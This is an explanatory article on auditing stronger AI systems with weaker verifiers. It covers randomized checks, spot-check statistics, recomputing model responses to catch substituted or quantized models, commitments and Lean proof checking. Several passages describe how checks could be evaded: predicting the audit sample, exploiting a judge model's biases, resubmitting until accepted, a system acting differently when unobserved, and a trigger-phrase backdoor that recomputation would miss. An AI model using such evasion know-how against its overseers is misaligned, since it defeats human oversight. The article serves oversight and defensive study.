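# Using weaker or simpler verifiers to audit the outputs of stronger AI systems

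## How a weaker verifier can check a stronger system

Output verification means deciding whether to accept or reject an AI system's output. The verifier, which may be a person, a smaller model or a fixed procedure, checks the outputs of the audited system. Verification is hard when the audited system is more capable than the verifier, so that the verifier could not have written the proof, program or analysis it has to judge. These cases belong to scalable oversight, a wider field that studies how people can supervise AI systems that outperform them.

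Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots and AI agents, have made this a practical matter. Shu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof*, describe a division of labour that has emerged in mathematics and software, in which a model searches for a proof and a person or a checking program decides whether it holds. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, consider a user who receives an argument they could not have produced. The user can't establish that the argument is correct by asking the model to explain itself, because an explanation can be plausible without reflecting how the model reached its answer. Zhang and colleagues instead look for checks that a false claim has a known chance of failing, whatever the model replies.

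### Why checking can cost less than producing

Schoolchildren check a subtraction by adding. If a − b = c, then c + b should equal a. Here the check is about as hard as the original problem, but for other tasks, checking an answer is much easier than finding one. One such task is finding a route through a network that visits every point exactly once. No known method does this quickly for every large network, but anyone can check a proposed route by following it.

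A verifier can often do less work if the system supplies extra information with its answer. Namjoshi and Zuck, in *Program Correctness through Self-Certification*, use sorting as their example. A correctly sorted list must be in order and contain the same numbers as the original. The verifier can check the order in one pass through the list. Checking that the numbers are the same is about as hard as sorting them, unless the sorting program also provides a record of each number's position in the original list. With that record, which computer scientists call a certificate, a second pass is enough.

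A certificate can be easy to check even when no general method can determine whether one exists. Suppose someone claims that a program will eventually stop. The number of steps it takes is a certificate, because the verifier can run the program for that many steps and see whether it stops. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether such a number exists. Running the program is not enough, because a program that has not stopped yet may still stop.

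The verifier's advantage may hold for a claim but not for its opposite. A single route that meets the requirements proves that a network has such a route. To prove that it has none, one could list every possible path and show that each fails, but the list would be very long, and the verifier would still need a reason to believe it was complete. Similarly, one failing input proves that a program has a bug, but no single input proves that it has none.

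### Freivalds' test

In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Mārtiņš Freivalds published a check that shows the whole idea in a few lines. The audited system receives two matrices A and B, each a square grid of numbers with n rows and n columns, and returns a third matrix C, claiming that C = AB. Recomputing the product by the schoolbook method takes n³ multiplications, since each of the n² entries needs n of them. The verifier does this instead:

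1. It draws a random vector r, a column of n entries, tossing a coin to make each entry 0 or 1.
2. It computes Br, and then multiplies the result by A to get A(Br).
3. It computes Cr.
4. It accepts if A(Br) and Cr are equal, and rejects otherwise.

Each of the three multiplications involves one matrix and one vector and takes about n² steps. The verifier never computes AB.

If C is right, the two sides always agree. If C is wrong, the difference D = AB − C has a nonzero entry d in some row i and column j. The test can pass only if row i of D, multiplied by r, gives zero. Suppose the coins have been tossed for every entry of r except the j-th, and the terms for those entries add up to s. The total is then either s or s + d, depending on the last coin. Because d is not zero, at most one of these totals is zero, so the test detects the error with probability at least one half.

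The bound is tight in a small example. Let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but suppose the audited system returns 51 in place of 50. The vectors (0, 0) and (1, 0) multiply the wrong entry by zero, so the test misses the error. With (0, 1), the verifier gets (22, 50) from A and B and (22, 51) from the returned matrix. The vector (1, 1) also exposes the error, so two of the four possible vectors catch it.

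If the check is repeated with k independent random vectors, a wrong product passes every time with probability at most 2^−k, which is less than one in a million for 20 vectors. For matrices with 10,000 rows, 20 rounds take about 6 billion steps, compared with a trillion multiplications for the schoolbook method.

Some methods multiply matrices faster than the schoolbook one, and for half a century mathematicians did not know whether recomputing a product could become almost as fast as checking it. Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) reports that on 24 November 2026 OpenAI released a preprint arguing that it cannot, together with a formal proof for the proof-checking program Lean. Under the formal theorem, the best possible method built from additions, subtractions and multiplications needs on the order of n^(9/4) operations, up to arbitrarily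 small margins in the exponent. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) describes an outside rebuild of the Lean proof, which two separate checking programs accepted. By that theorem, the advantage of an n² check over the best such method grows only as roughly the fourth root of n. At 10,000 rows the fourth root is 10, which is less than the factor of 20 added by repeating the check 20 times. Checking still saves a lot at that size because the multiplication methods people actually use are far slower than the theoretical limit.

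### Less computation, less knowledge, less intelligence

Freivalds' verifier is weaker than the system it audits only in computing power. With enough time, it could multiply the matrices itself.

A verifier can also lack knowledge. Suppose a program claims that a certain network cannot be drawn on paper without lines crossing. Kuratowski's theorem guarantees that every such network contains one of two small forbidden patterns, so the program can give the pattern as its certificate. The pattern is easy to trace through the network, but as Namjoshi and Zuck remark, someone who does not know the theorem may not see why it proves anything. The verifier can overcome this weakness by looking up the theorem or relying on others who have proved it.

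Lower general intelligence is harder to make up for. A less intelligent verifier may fail to follow an argument, overlook a misleading step, or not know what to ask, and extra time or a reference book may not help. Near the limit of its competence, a verifier can reject good answers and miss flawed arguments. *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes experiments in which one language model questioned another and then accepted or rejected its answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, the difference in accuracy between accepted and rejected answers nearly disappeared, and the verdicts were close to chance.

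A weaker verifier can make small checks instead of judging the whole output at once. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an organiser who receives a conference schedule too complicated to have built by hand. The organiser can still pick one requirement at random, such as that a certain speaker is never in two rooms at once, and compare the entries. If the schedule has J requirements and violates at least one, this check will find a violation with probability at least 1/J. They also applied their model to a person checking a matrix product. Under assumed figures for mental load, five small randomised checks met their error targets, but multiplying the matrices outright with the same effort did not.

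Splitting does not always work, though. Zhang and colleagues cite 2020 experiments in which each human judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their judgements of single steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable. A step in an argument may require much more interpretation than a comparison of two schedule entries, which requires almost none.

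### Completeness, soundness and error rates

When the audited system must also convince the verifier that its answer is right, it is called the prover. A good arrangement between the two is both complete and sound. Completeness means that the verifier accepts correct outputs when the prover supports them honestly. Soundness means that the verifier rejects incorrect outputs whatever the prover does, except with a small stated probability. Both properties are needed, because a verifier could be perfectly sound by rejecting everything or perfectly complete by accepting everything.

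The model comes from cryptography and the theory of computation. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1985), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*, paired a verifier that must work quickly and may toss coins with a prover that has unlimited computing power and time. They contrasted proofs that can be "written down in a book" with those that can be "explained in class", where the listener asks questions. Their definition states the two conditions without the names that later became standard. They also noted that the verifier need not trust the prover, or even know what it is, as long as it can trust its own coin tosses. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989), in the journal version, *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*, note that repeating the exchange many times and taking a majority vote makes errors rarer.

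Shu and colleagues illustrate the model with a claim for which nobody knows a short certificate in general: that two networks are truly different, so that no relabelling of points turns one into the other. The verifier secretly picks one of the two, shuffles its labels and asks the prover which one it was. If the networks differ, a powerful enough prover can always answer. If they are really the same network, the shuffled copy holds no trace of the verifier's choice, and the most powerful prover imaginable is right only half the time. Repeating the question shrinks the error just as in Freivalds' test. (Later work has adapted such questioning to AI models.)

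In practice, auditors usually measure a verifier's error rates rather than establish its soundness. The false acceptance rate is the share of incorrect outputs that the verifier accepts, and the false rejection rate is the share of correct outputs that it rejects. Both are averages over some collection of outputs, whereas soundness is a guarantee against every prover. A model used as a judge may have a low false acceptance rate on a test set and still favour, say, longer answers. A prover that discovers this can get wrong answers accepted far more often than the measured rate suggests. Zhang and colleagues therefore allow a model as a checker only where someone can bound its errors against every prover strategy, a requirement that few model judges could meet today.

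In practice, completeness also depends on the prover being able to supply the proof. Shu and colleagues gave models 100 tasks in which the claim was true and the verifier almost never rejected a valid proof. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol passed only 62 on average. It failed eight of the 40 tasks that called for several rounds of questions even though it had found the right method.

More rounds of checking make a false claim less likely to pass, but they also give human verifiers more chances to make a mistake and reject a true one. If there is a 98% chance in each round that the model answers adequately and the person checks correctly, a true claim passes 20 rounds with probability 0.98^20, or about 67%.

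### The arithmetic of spot checks

Often the verifier can check single outputs well but cannot afford to check them all. A spot check is a close check of a random sample. Let f be the share of bad outputs in a large batch. One randomly chosen output is good with probability 1 − f, and n of them are all good with probability (1 − f)^n. The chance of finding at least one bad output is therefore

1 − (1 − f)^n

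If 1% of the outputs in a batch are faulty, a random sample of 299 has just over a 95% chance of including at least one faulty output. The size of the batch hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample.

| Share of bad outputs | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one | Checks for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

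The same formula gives an upper bound on f when n checks find nothing wrong. Setting (1 − f)^n equal to 5% and solving for f gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After 300 clean checks, the 95% upper bound on f is about 1%. If the true share were higher than that, the chance of 300 clean checks in a row would be less than 5%.

These figures assume that the verifier recognises every bad output it checks. If it misses half of them, each check finds a bad output with probability f/2 instead of f, and the number of checks needed rises from 299 to 598.

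Spot checks often miss rare faults. If a batch of 10,000 outputs contains a single bad one, a random sample of 100 misses it 99% of the time. The verifier must check 9,500 outputs to have a 95% chance of catching it. Freivalds' test avoids this limit for matrix products by combining many entries into each check. A 10,000-by-10,000 matrix product has 100 million entries, and checking 100 of them at random would find a single wrong entry once in a million attempts. Freivalds' test uses a random vector to add up about half the entries in each row, so it detects the same error half the time.

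The sample also has to be unpredictable. The formula assumes that bad outputs are as likely to be sampled as good ones, and this fails if the audited system can predict the selection. If it can predict that the verifier will check every hundredth output, it can produce good outputs there and bad ones elsewhere, and the sample will contain no errors however large f is. Even if the system isn't trying to evade the check, a reviewer who picks the shortest outputs because they are quick to read may miss the kind of task where errors are concentrated. Freivalds' test also fails if the vector is predictable. In the small example, a system that can predict the vector (1, 1) can return a first row of (20, 21) instead of (19, 22). Both rows add up to 41, so the false product passes. The safe order is to fix the outputs before drawing the sample.

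### How far to trust an accepted output

A verifier's error rates do not by themselves give the chance that an accepted output is correct. That also depends on how often the audited system is right to begin with. Let p be the share of correct outputs, r the false rejection rate and a the false acceptance rate. Correct outputs that pass make up p(1 − r) of the total, and incorrect ones that pass make up (1 − p)a. The probability that an accepted output is correct is the first as a share of both:

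p(1 − r) / (p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a)

The table applies this to two verifiers that each reject 5% of correct outputs.

| Share of outputs that are correct | Accepted outputs that are correct, if a = 10% | If a = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 98.8% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 90.5% | 99.0% |
| 10% | 51.4% | 91.3% |
| 1% | 8.8% | 49.0% |

A verifier that looks excellent on easy work can thus be nearly useless on work where the audited system is usually wrong, even if the verifier's error rates stay the same. Those rates will probably change too, because harder outputs also tend to be harder to judge. When a rises until it equals 1 − r, the verifier accepts good and bad outputs equally often, so the formula gives p and acceptance carries no information. Near-chance verdicts like those on Humanity's Last Exam come close to this.

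Resubmission causes a similar problem. If a = 1% and the audited system is allowed to keep trying, the verifier has a 63% chance of accepting at least one of 100 independent wrong attempts. Someone who sees only the accepted attempt, and not the rejected ones, will trust it far too much.

### One output, a batch or the whole system

Freivalds' test supports the claim that one particular product is right, except with probability 2^−k. It doesn't show how the audited system found the product or whether the next one will be right. The computer scientist Manuel Blum gave program checkers the same restriction in the late 1980s. As UC Davis' *Lecture 10* defines it, a checker must approve a program that is right on every input and must almost certainly report an error when the program is wrong on the input being checked, but it need not notice errors on other inputs. Even a claim that one output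 is right depends on a specification, an exact statement of what the output must satisfy. The specification for a matrix product is one equation, but nobody has written one as precise for a legal summary or a research plan, and Namjoshi and Zuck leave open how to certify machine-learning models on such tasks.

A verifier that spot-checks a batch of outputs can conclude that probably no more than a certain share of the batch is bad. This conclusion applies only to that batch, and any individual unchecked output could still be bad.

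A claim about the system covers outputs it has not yet produced. For ordinary software, engineers can sometimes prove that a program meets its specification on every possible input, but this takes a lot of work. Namjoshi and Zuck cite a 1,000-line compiler component whose proof ran to 10,000 lines and took more than a person-year. Making a component of the same kind produce a certificate on each run took 200 extra lines and three person-weeks, but each certificate covers only the run that produced it.

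Without a proof of that kind, the auditor has to infer the quality of future outputs from past ones. This inference requires future tasks to resemble past ones and the system to behave the same way when nobody is checking. Suppose a verifier checks all 10,000 outputs that a system produced last month and finds every one correct. The auditor can then be as sure of that batch as of the checks themselves. For next month's outputs, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 0.03% bad, provided the tasks are of the same kind and the system has not changed. If the system would act differently on a rare kind of request that nobody made last month, the 10,000 checks would not reveal it.

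## Recomputing a sample of a model's responses

Many companies sell access to language models that they did not make, running them on their own hardware. The customer sees only the text that comes back. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes a provider's incentive to advertise Llama-3.1-405B, a Meta model with 405 billion weights (the numbers a model learns in training), but secretly serve the 70-billion-weight version, which costs much less to run. Mistakes can also degrade a service. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) mentions a bug at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks and made its models put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts.

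If the weights are public, an auditor can recompute a sample of responses on a trusted copy of the model. The verifier is a fixed procedure that compares numbers. The auditor needs a machine that can run the model but doesn't need to understand the responses, so the check works equally well on a shopping list and on a proof the auditor can't follow.

### Why identical runs differ

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling procedure then picks one partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the procedure always picks the token with the highest score. The same prompt should then give the same text every time, but it often doesn't, as Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out. Karvonen and colleagues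 cite the company's experiment with one of Alibaba's Qwen models, in which 1,000 runs of one prompt at temperature zero gave 80 different texts.

A recomputed response can differ from the original because of rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. Suppose a machine keeps three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it gets 100.4 and rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 changes nothing. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. The order of additions on a graphics processor (GPU) varies with the type of chip, the software and the number of other requests it is handling. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which of two almost tied tokens the model picks, and the rest of the response then continues from different text.

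Tight control of the hardware can remove the problem. *EigenAI* (2026) reports that 10,000 runs on two machines with Nvidia H100 GPUs matched bit for bit, although the older A100 still gave slightly different logits. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) simulates a GPU's rounding in software so that a verifier can reproduce it exactly. Without methods like these, a verifier has to decide how much disagreement to tolerate.

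### How Token-DiFR works

Karvonen and colleagues call their main method Token-DiFR, for "token divergence from reference". It removes the randomness of sampling and measures the remaining disagreement.

1. The provider and the verifier agree on a specification: the weights, the numerical precision, the sampling settings and a random seed. The seed is a number from which both computers generate the same sequence of "random" numbers.
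2. The provider generates a response and returns it.
3. The verifier feeds the prompt and the whole response into its trusted copy, which computes logits for every position.
4. At each position, the verifier uses the seed to work out which token it would have picked, and measures how far the provider's token fell short of that choice.
5. It averages these shortfalls over many tokens and rejects the batch if the average exceeds a threshold.

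In step 3 the verifier always continues from the provider's text rather than its own, so one flipped token causes one small disagreement and does not disrupt the rest of the comparison.

The shortfall has a simple formula. Write ℓᵢ for the logit of token i, T for the temperature and gᵢ for a random number that the seed determines. Common serving software picks the token with the largest value of

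zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T·gᵢ

If gᵢ follows the Gumbel distribution, this is equivalent to drawing a token according to the model's probabilities. If the verifier would have picked token v and the provider returned token p, the shortfall is z_v − z_p. The shortfall is zero when the tokens match, and the method caps it so that a few extreme values cannot dominate the average.

Suppose the two best candidates at some position have values of 9.31 and 9.30. Rounding can easily reverse them, which produces a shortfall of 0.01. If the provider instead returned a token with a value of 6.31, the shortfall would be 3, which rounding would very rarely produce. To set the threshold, the verifier runs the specification on trusted machines, using several types if necessary, and treats the spread of their scores as harmless noise.

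Without the seed, a verifier can only check whether the provider's tokens were likely. The usual measure is cross-entropy, which averages how improbable each token is under the trusted model. Substituting a cheaper model tends to raise this average, but the provider can lower the temperature until it returns to normal. When Karvonen and colleagues tested this, detection by cross-entropy fell almost to chance, while Token-DiFR still detected the altered models.

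### The experiments

They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model that uses only some of its 30 billion weights for each token. Each model answered 2,000 prompts with up to 512 tokens per answer. The honest runs varied the type of GPU, the number of GPUs sharing the work and the serving software. The altered runs each changed one thing:

- 4-bit quantization, which stores each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 and so cuts the memory for weights to about a quarter, at some cost in accuracy
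- an 8-bit cache, which does something similar to the model's stored record of the earlier text
- a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0
- the wrong seed

A further test simulated a bug that picked 1% of tokens without regard to the model's preferences.

The main measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random altered batch scores worse than a random honest one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. For 4-bit quantization of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models, Token-DiFR reached an AUC of 0.9993 with 300 tokens, about the length of a short answer.

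That figure covers every threshold, including ones that would reject many honest providers. An auditor who accuses providers needs a low false rejection rate. The table gives the AUC for the same model when the false rejection rate stays below 1%, where 0.5 again means guessing.

| Tokens in batch | Wrong seed | 4-bit weights | 8-bit cache | Temperature 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | 0.792 | 0.537 | 0.499 |
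| 300 | 1.000 | 0.977 | 0.587 | 0.498 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.718 | 0.498 |
| 3,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.930 | 0.498 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.498 |

The method needs this many tokens because a degraded model usually produces the same token as the original. The 4-bit version of Qwen3-30B-A3B matched the verifier's token 93% of the time, compared with 97% for an honest run on an A100. Token-DiFR did not detect the small temperature change in this setting, although cross-entropy did. Token-DiFR did detect it when the verifier used the same hardware and software as the provider.

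Noise from honest runs can be as large as the effect of cheating. When Qwen3-30B-A3B ran on different serving software, from Hugging Face, the average shortfall was 0.06, slightly more than the 0.05 of the 4-bit model. (Both averages leave out tokens that the verifier's sampling filters ruled out entirely, which were more common with the 4-bit model.) Karvonen and colleagues judged this too large to count as noise and left those runs out of their main results for that model, so the figures in the table look better than they would with every honest run included. *Detecting 4-Bit Adversaries at the Token Level* reports that Token-DiFR flagged honest 4-bit services as malicious when the reference was a full-precision model. The false alarms stopped when the verifier calibrated against a clean model at the same precision. The reliability of a threshold therefore depends on deciding correctly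 which differences the specification allows.

At temperature zero there is no randomness to share, so a customer can run the check without the provider's help. Karvonen and colleagues did this in November 2025 with five companies serving Llama 3.1 8B, using about 500,000 tokens from each. Groq's responses were close to the full-precision reference, and SiliconFlow's matched the 8-bit version it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged more, but Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older prompt format, which probably explains much of their divergence. A dishonest provider could pass this audit by serving the proper model only at temperature zero, which many customers don't use.

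### Why checking is cheaper than generating

A model has to generate its response one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. For each new token, the GPU has to read the weights from memory again, and it spends much of its time waiting for them. A verifier already has the finished text, so it can process all the positions together and use each read of the weights for hundreds of tokens. This takes about the same amount of arithmetic, but the GPU spends less time waiting.

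Checking a response takes less compute than generating it, but estimates of the difference vary widely. Karvonen and colleagues put it at three to five times in practice. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 100 times. *VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that checking takes about 1% as much compute as generating, though its timings of 33 milliseconds for checking and 1,278 for generation give 2.6%. Busy providers also generate responses for many customers at once, which shares each reading of the weights among them and narrows the gap. Most of the reduction in the auditor's compute comes from sampling. Even at Karvonen and colleagues' lower estimate, an auditor who recomputes 1% of responses uses between 0.2% and 0.33% of the compute the provider used to generate them all.

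### Fingerprints of the model's internal state

When the provider's token matches the verifier's, Token-DiFR gets almost no information from it. The activations, the thousands of intermediate numbers a model computes at each position, reveal more, because an altered model changes them even when the chosen token stays the same. Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, found a similarly wide gap when they compared complete sets of logits. Rounding noise shifted the logits by a total of at most 10.91, whereas a single step of further training shifted them by at least 471.

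Sending every activation would take too much bandwidth. In Activation-DiFR, a second method from Karvonen and colleagues, the provider compresses the activations into a fingerprint of a few numbers by multiplying them by a random matrix that it shares with the verifier. This roughly preserves the distances between activations. The verifier computes a fingerprint from its own activations in the same way and measures the distance between the two. In detecting 4-bit quantization of Qwen3-30B-A3B, two tokens gave an AUC of 0.9997, and four tokens gave 1.0000 even at a false rejection rate below 1%. Activation-DiFR needs no shared sampling seed, but the provider has to modify its software to record the fingerprints.

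TOPLOC, which Ong and colleagues developed at the company Prime Intellect, records the 128 largest activations in the model's last layer once every 32 tokens, because large values survive changes in rounding better than small ones. It stores them as the coefficients of a polynomial, which takes 258 bytes instead of the 262,000 needed for the full activations. In the original tests, it accepted every honest run across two types of GPU and rejected every substituted model and every altered prompt, including one that told the model to advertise a vitamin supplement. It had trouble distinguishing 8-bit from 16-bit precision. In later comparisons, *TensorCommitments* (2026) reported that TOPLOC detected 82.59% of attacks and the paper's own method detected 96.02%, and Karvonen and colleagues found that Activation-DiFR matched TOPLOC's accuracy with 25 to 75% less data.

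As Ong and colleagues acknowledge, a provider can defeat all fingerprints of this type by letting a small model write the text and then running the advertised model over it to obtain genuine fingerprints. This would still save some compute, because processing finished text takes less compute than generating it, although Karvonen and colleagues argue that a provider who has to run the advertised model anyway saves nothing. Token-DiFR closes this loophole, since the small model's tokens would not be the ones the seed determines. Its developers recommend using both methods together for critical applications.

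### Fixing the records before drawing the sample

An unpredictable sample is not enough if the provider can change its records after learning which ones the verifier will check. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) describes how a provider can deceive an auditor by serving customers from a cheaper model and answering the auditor's questions from the advertised one.

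The remedy is for the provider to commit to its records before the draw. It computes a short code, or hash, from each record, then repeatedly combines the hashes in pairs until only one remains. It publishes this last hash, which is the root of a structure called a Merkle tree. Changing any record would change the root. When the verifier later asks for record 5,012, the provider supplies the record and the few hashes that link it to the root, and the verifier can confirm that the record is the original.

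A customer who sets the seed and keeps the responses has a fixed record, which is enough to run Token-DiFR. An auditor who works from the provider's own logs, or anyone who collects fingerprints afterward, does not have the protection of a fixed record.

VeriLLM applies the idea to a network of strangers who rent out their computers and have no verifier they all trust. One computer runs the model and commits to its activations. Others, which the system picks at random, recompute them and commit to their own results. After everyone has committed, a random draw decides which values they must all reveal. Verifiers must reveal values too because most work is honest, so a verifier could otherwise skip the recomputation, approve everything and still collect its fee. Wang and colleagues report that the system caught more than 99.9% of 8-bit substitutions and more than 99.8% of forged outputs. When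 they cut the sample from 1% to 0.2%, undetected cheating rose from under 0.01% to 1.6%. Without the commitments, 17.2% of tampering went undetected. The scheme assumes that most verifiers in the network are honest.

### The cost of cryptographic proofs

A cryptographic proof requires neither the trusted copy nor the statistical threshold. The provider computes a proof that the declared model produced the output, and the verifier checks it without rerunning the model. This gives soundness in the strict sense, which is a stronger guarantee than a low measured error rate.

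The provider has to do the extra work of producing the proof. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) timed zkLLM, a proof system from 2024, on a 7-billion-weight model. It took 388 seconds to produce a proof and 2.36 seconds to check it. Ong and colleagues had estimated that proving a 2,000-token response from a 13-billion-weight model would take weeks, because they multiplied the time for one proof by 2,000. This estimate looks far too high, since a single proof can cover all the tokens of a finished text. *Sable* (2026) puts zkLLM's proving time at 30.2 trillionths of a second per weight per token, or about 13 minutes for such a response. Sable, a newer system, needs 0.48 to 0.75 trillionths on a 32-billion-weight model, partly because it was run on a faster GPU. At that rate, proving 2,000 tokens from the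 32-billion-weight model takes between 30 and 50 seconds. Recomputing them takes about 130 trillion arithmetic operations, which a current data-centre GPU can do in under a second, and Token-DiFR adds no work for the provider.

Anchuri and colleagues propose a compromise in which the provider commits to all the intermediate values of a run and then reveals only those along a few random paths from the output back to the input. They measured 5.8 milliseconds for the commitment and 12.44 milliseconds for the check, although the proof grew from 183 kilobytes to about 3.4 megabytes. The compromise weakens soundness. All the cheating strategies they tried failed, but a cleverer one might succeed.

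### Access to the weights

Token-DiFR, Activation-DiFR and TOPLOC all require the verifier to hold the model's weights. Customers can therefore use them to check open models, but not closed ones such as OpenAI's or Anthropic's best systems. The owner of a closed model can still monitor its own servers, or give an outside auditor access. *IMMACULATE* (2026) describes an audit that keeps the weights secret. The provider publishes a hash of its model, and the auditor sends requests that look like any customer's. The auditor demands a proof for a response only after receiving it.

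Other audits use only the returned text. *API-TAIL* (2026), for example, accepts a higher risk of error, allowing up to a 10% chance of flagging an honest provider. Even a verifier that has the weights must know exactly how the provider samples. Many providers speed up generation with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens for the large one to accept or reject. Karvonen and colleagues sketch a method for checking speculative decoding but have not tested it.

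### When only a few responses are altered

A provider can send most requests to the advertised model and divert the rest to a cheaper one. *API-TAIL* treats a small diverted share as the hard case and the one that matters commercially, because the provider saves money while most responses still come from the advertised model.

Averaging over a large batch hides this kind of cheating. If 1% of the responses come from a 4-bit model with an average shortfall of 0.05, the batch average rises by only 0.0005, and the honest A100 runs of Qwen3-30B-A3B already averaged 0.02. So the verifier has to judge each response separately, but then false alarms become a problem. If one response in 1,000 is altered and the verifier checks 3,000 responses with a false rejection rate of 1%, it will flag about 30 honest responses and at most about three altered ones. Activation fingerprints help because a single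 response contains more than enough tokens for a much stricter threshold.

The size of the sample still limits what the verifier can find. This matters little if the provider's motive is money, since diverting 0.1% of requests saves at most 0.1% of the cost. But it matters a great deal for sabotage, because someone who alters a single answer, or only the responses to one customer or on one subject, will escape detection if the sample includes none of those responses.

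### What a pass shows

A pass is evidence that the provider ran the declared computation on the sampled responses, within the verifier's chosen tolerance. This check can be useful for security as well as billing. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) applies the same approach to an attacker who has taken over a server and tries to smuggle out the model's weights by hiding them in ordinary responses. Fixing the seed leaves very few acceptable tokens at each position, so there is little room for a hidden message.

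Recomputation can't show that a model's answers are true or safe. If the declared model gives the wrong dose of a drug, the trusted copy will produce the same tokens. If someone trained a model to write insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears in the prompt, and then published its weights, every provider who served that model faithfully would pass the check.

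## Checking AI-written mathematics with a small proof checker

If an AI writes a mathematical proof in a formal language, a small program can check whether it is right. Recomputing the model's response can show only which model produced it. OpenAI and Anthropic both use Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof checker. According to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), Leonardo de Moura developed the first version at Microsoft in 2013 to prove that computer code was correct. Mathematicians later adopted it, but the big projects needed teams of volunteers to fill in the details of a proof. AI models now write Lean proofs that are millions of lines long.

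### How Lean checks a proof

A Lean theorem has two parts, a statement and a proof. Here is a theorem that 91 is the product of two whole numbers greater than 1:

```
theorem factors_of_91 : ∃ a b : Nat, a > 1 ∧ b > 1 ∧ a * b = 91 :=
  ⟨7, 13, by decide⟩
```

The first line is the statement, in which ∃ means "there exist" and ∧ means "and". The second line is the proof. It supplies the numbers 7 and 13, and "by decide" makes Lean check the rest by calculation. An AI could have found the two numbers by division, guessing or looking them up, and the check would be the same. If it had supplied 7 and 12, whose product is 84, Lean would have rejected the proof.

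Longer proofs go through the same process. Lean's front end reads the file, runs commands like "by decide" and produces a full proof with every step spelled out. The kernel, a much smaller program, then checks each step. In Lean, a statement is a type, which describes what counts as a proof of it. A proof of "P and Q" is a pair, a proof of P followed by a proof of Q. A proof of "if P, then Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. The kernel confirms that every piece of the proof has the type its place requires. The front end may contain mistakes, and an AI may add its own search programs to it, but a correct kernel will not accept a false theorem.

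A correct kernel is therefore sound against any prover, so there is no error rate to estimate. Completeness is harder in practice, because a true theorem fails the check until someone writes a formal proof of it. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and only about 45% came with Lean code, according to Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog. OpenAI has since retracted three of the papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code.

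A small kernel may still have to check a very large proof. Anthropic asked Buzzard to examine its 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. His own computer ran out of memory, and the code compiled only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some setting of n on-off switches satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three switches. Trying every setting takes 2^n attempts. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, that for some constant c greater than zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) cites Anthropic's count of more than 800 papers that assume this hypothesis or a stronger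 version.

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI released a refutation that its AI had found. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time of the new algorithm, leaving out a much smaller factor, as

2^O(n log log n / √log n)

where O means "up to a constant multiple". The hypothesis requires the exponent to stay above cn. Here the exponent divided by n is a multiple of log log n / √log n, which shrinks towards zero. With logarithms to base 2, it is about 0.13 when n is 2^10,000 and 0.02 when n is 2^1,000,000, so it eventually falls below any c.

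Nobody could have confirmed the speed-up by running the algorithm. Stefan Szeider of TU Wien calculated, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, that the version with this running time tries every setting unless the input has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses, which no computer could store. The evidence therefore has to be a proof, and OpenAI's was hard to read. Novaknown relays a report in *Science* that the first version was "completely unreadable" and that a team spent ten days rewriting it. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the company's new manuscripts as "a form of raw research data". The kernel could check the formal proof regardless of how readable the paper was.

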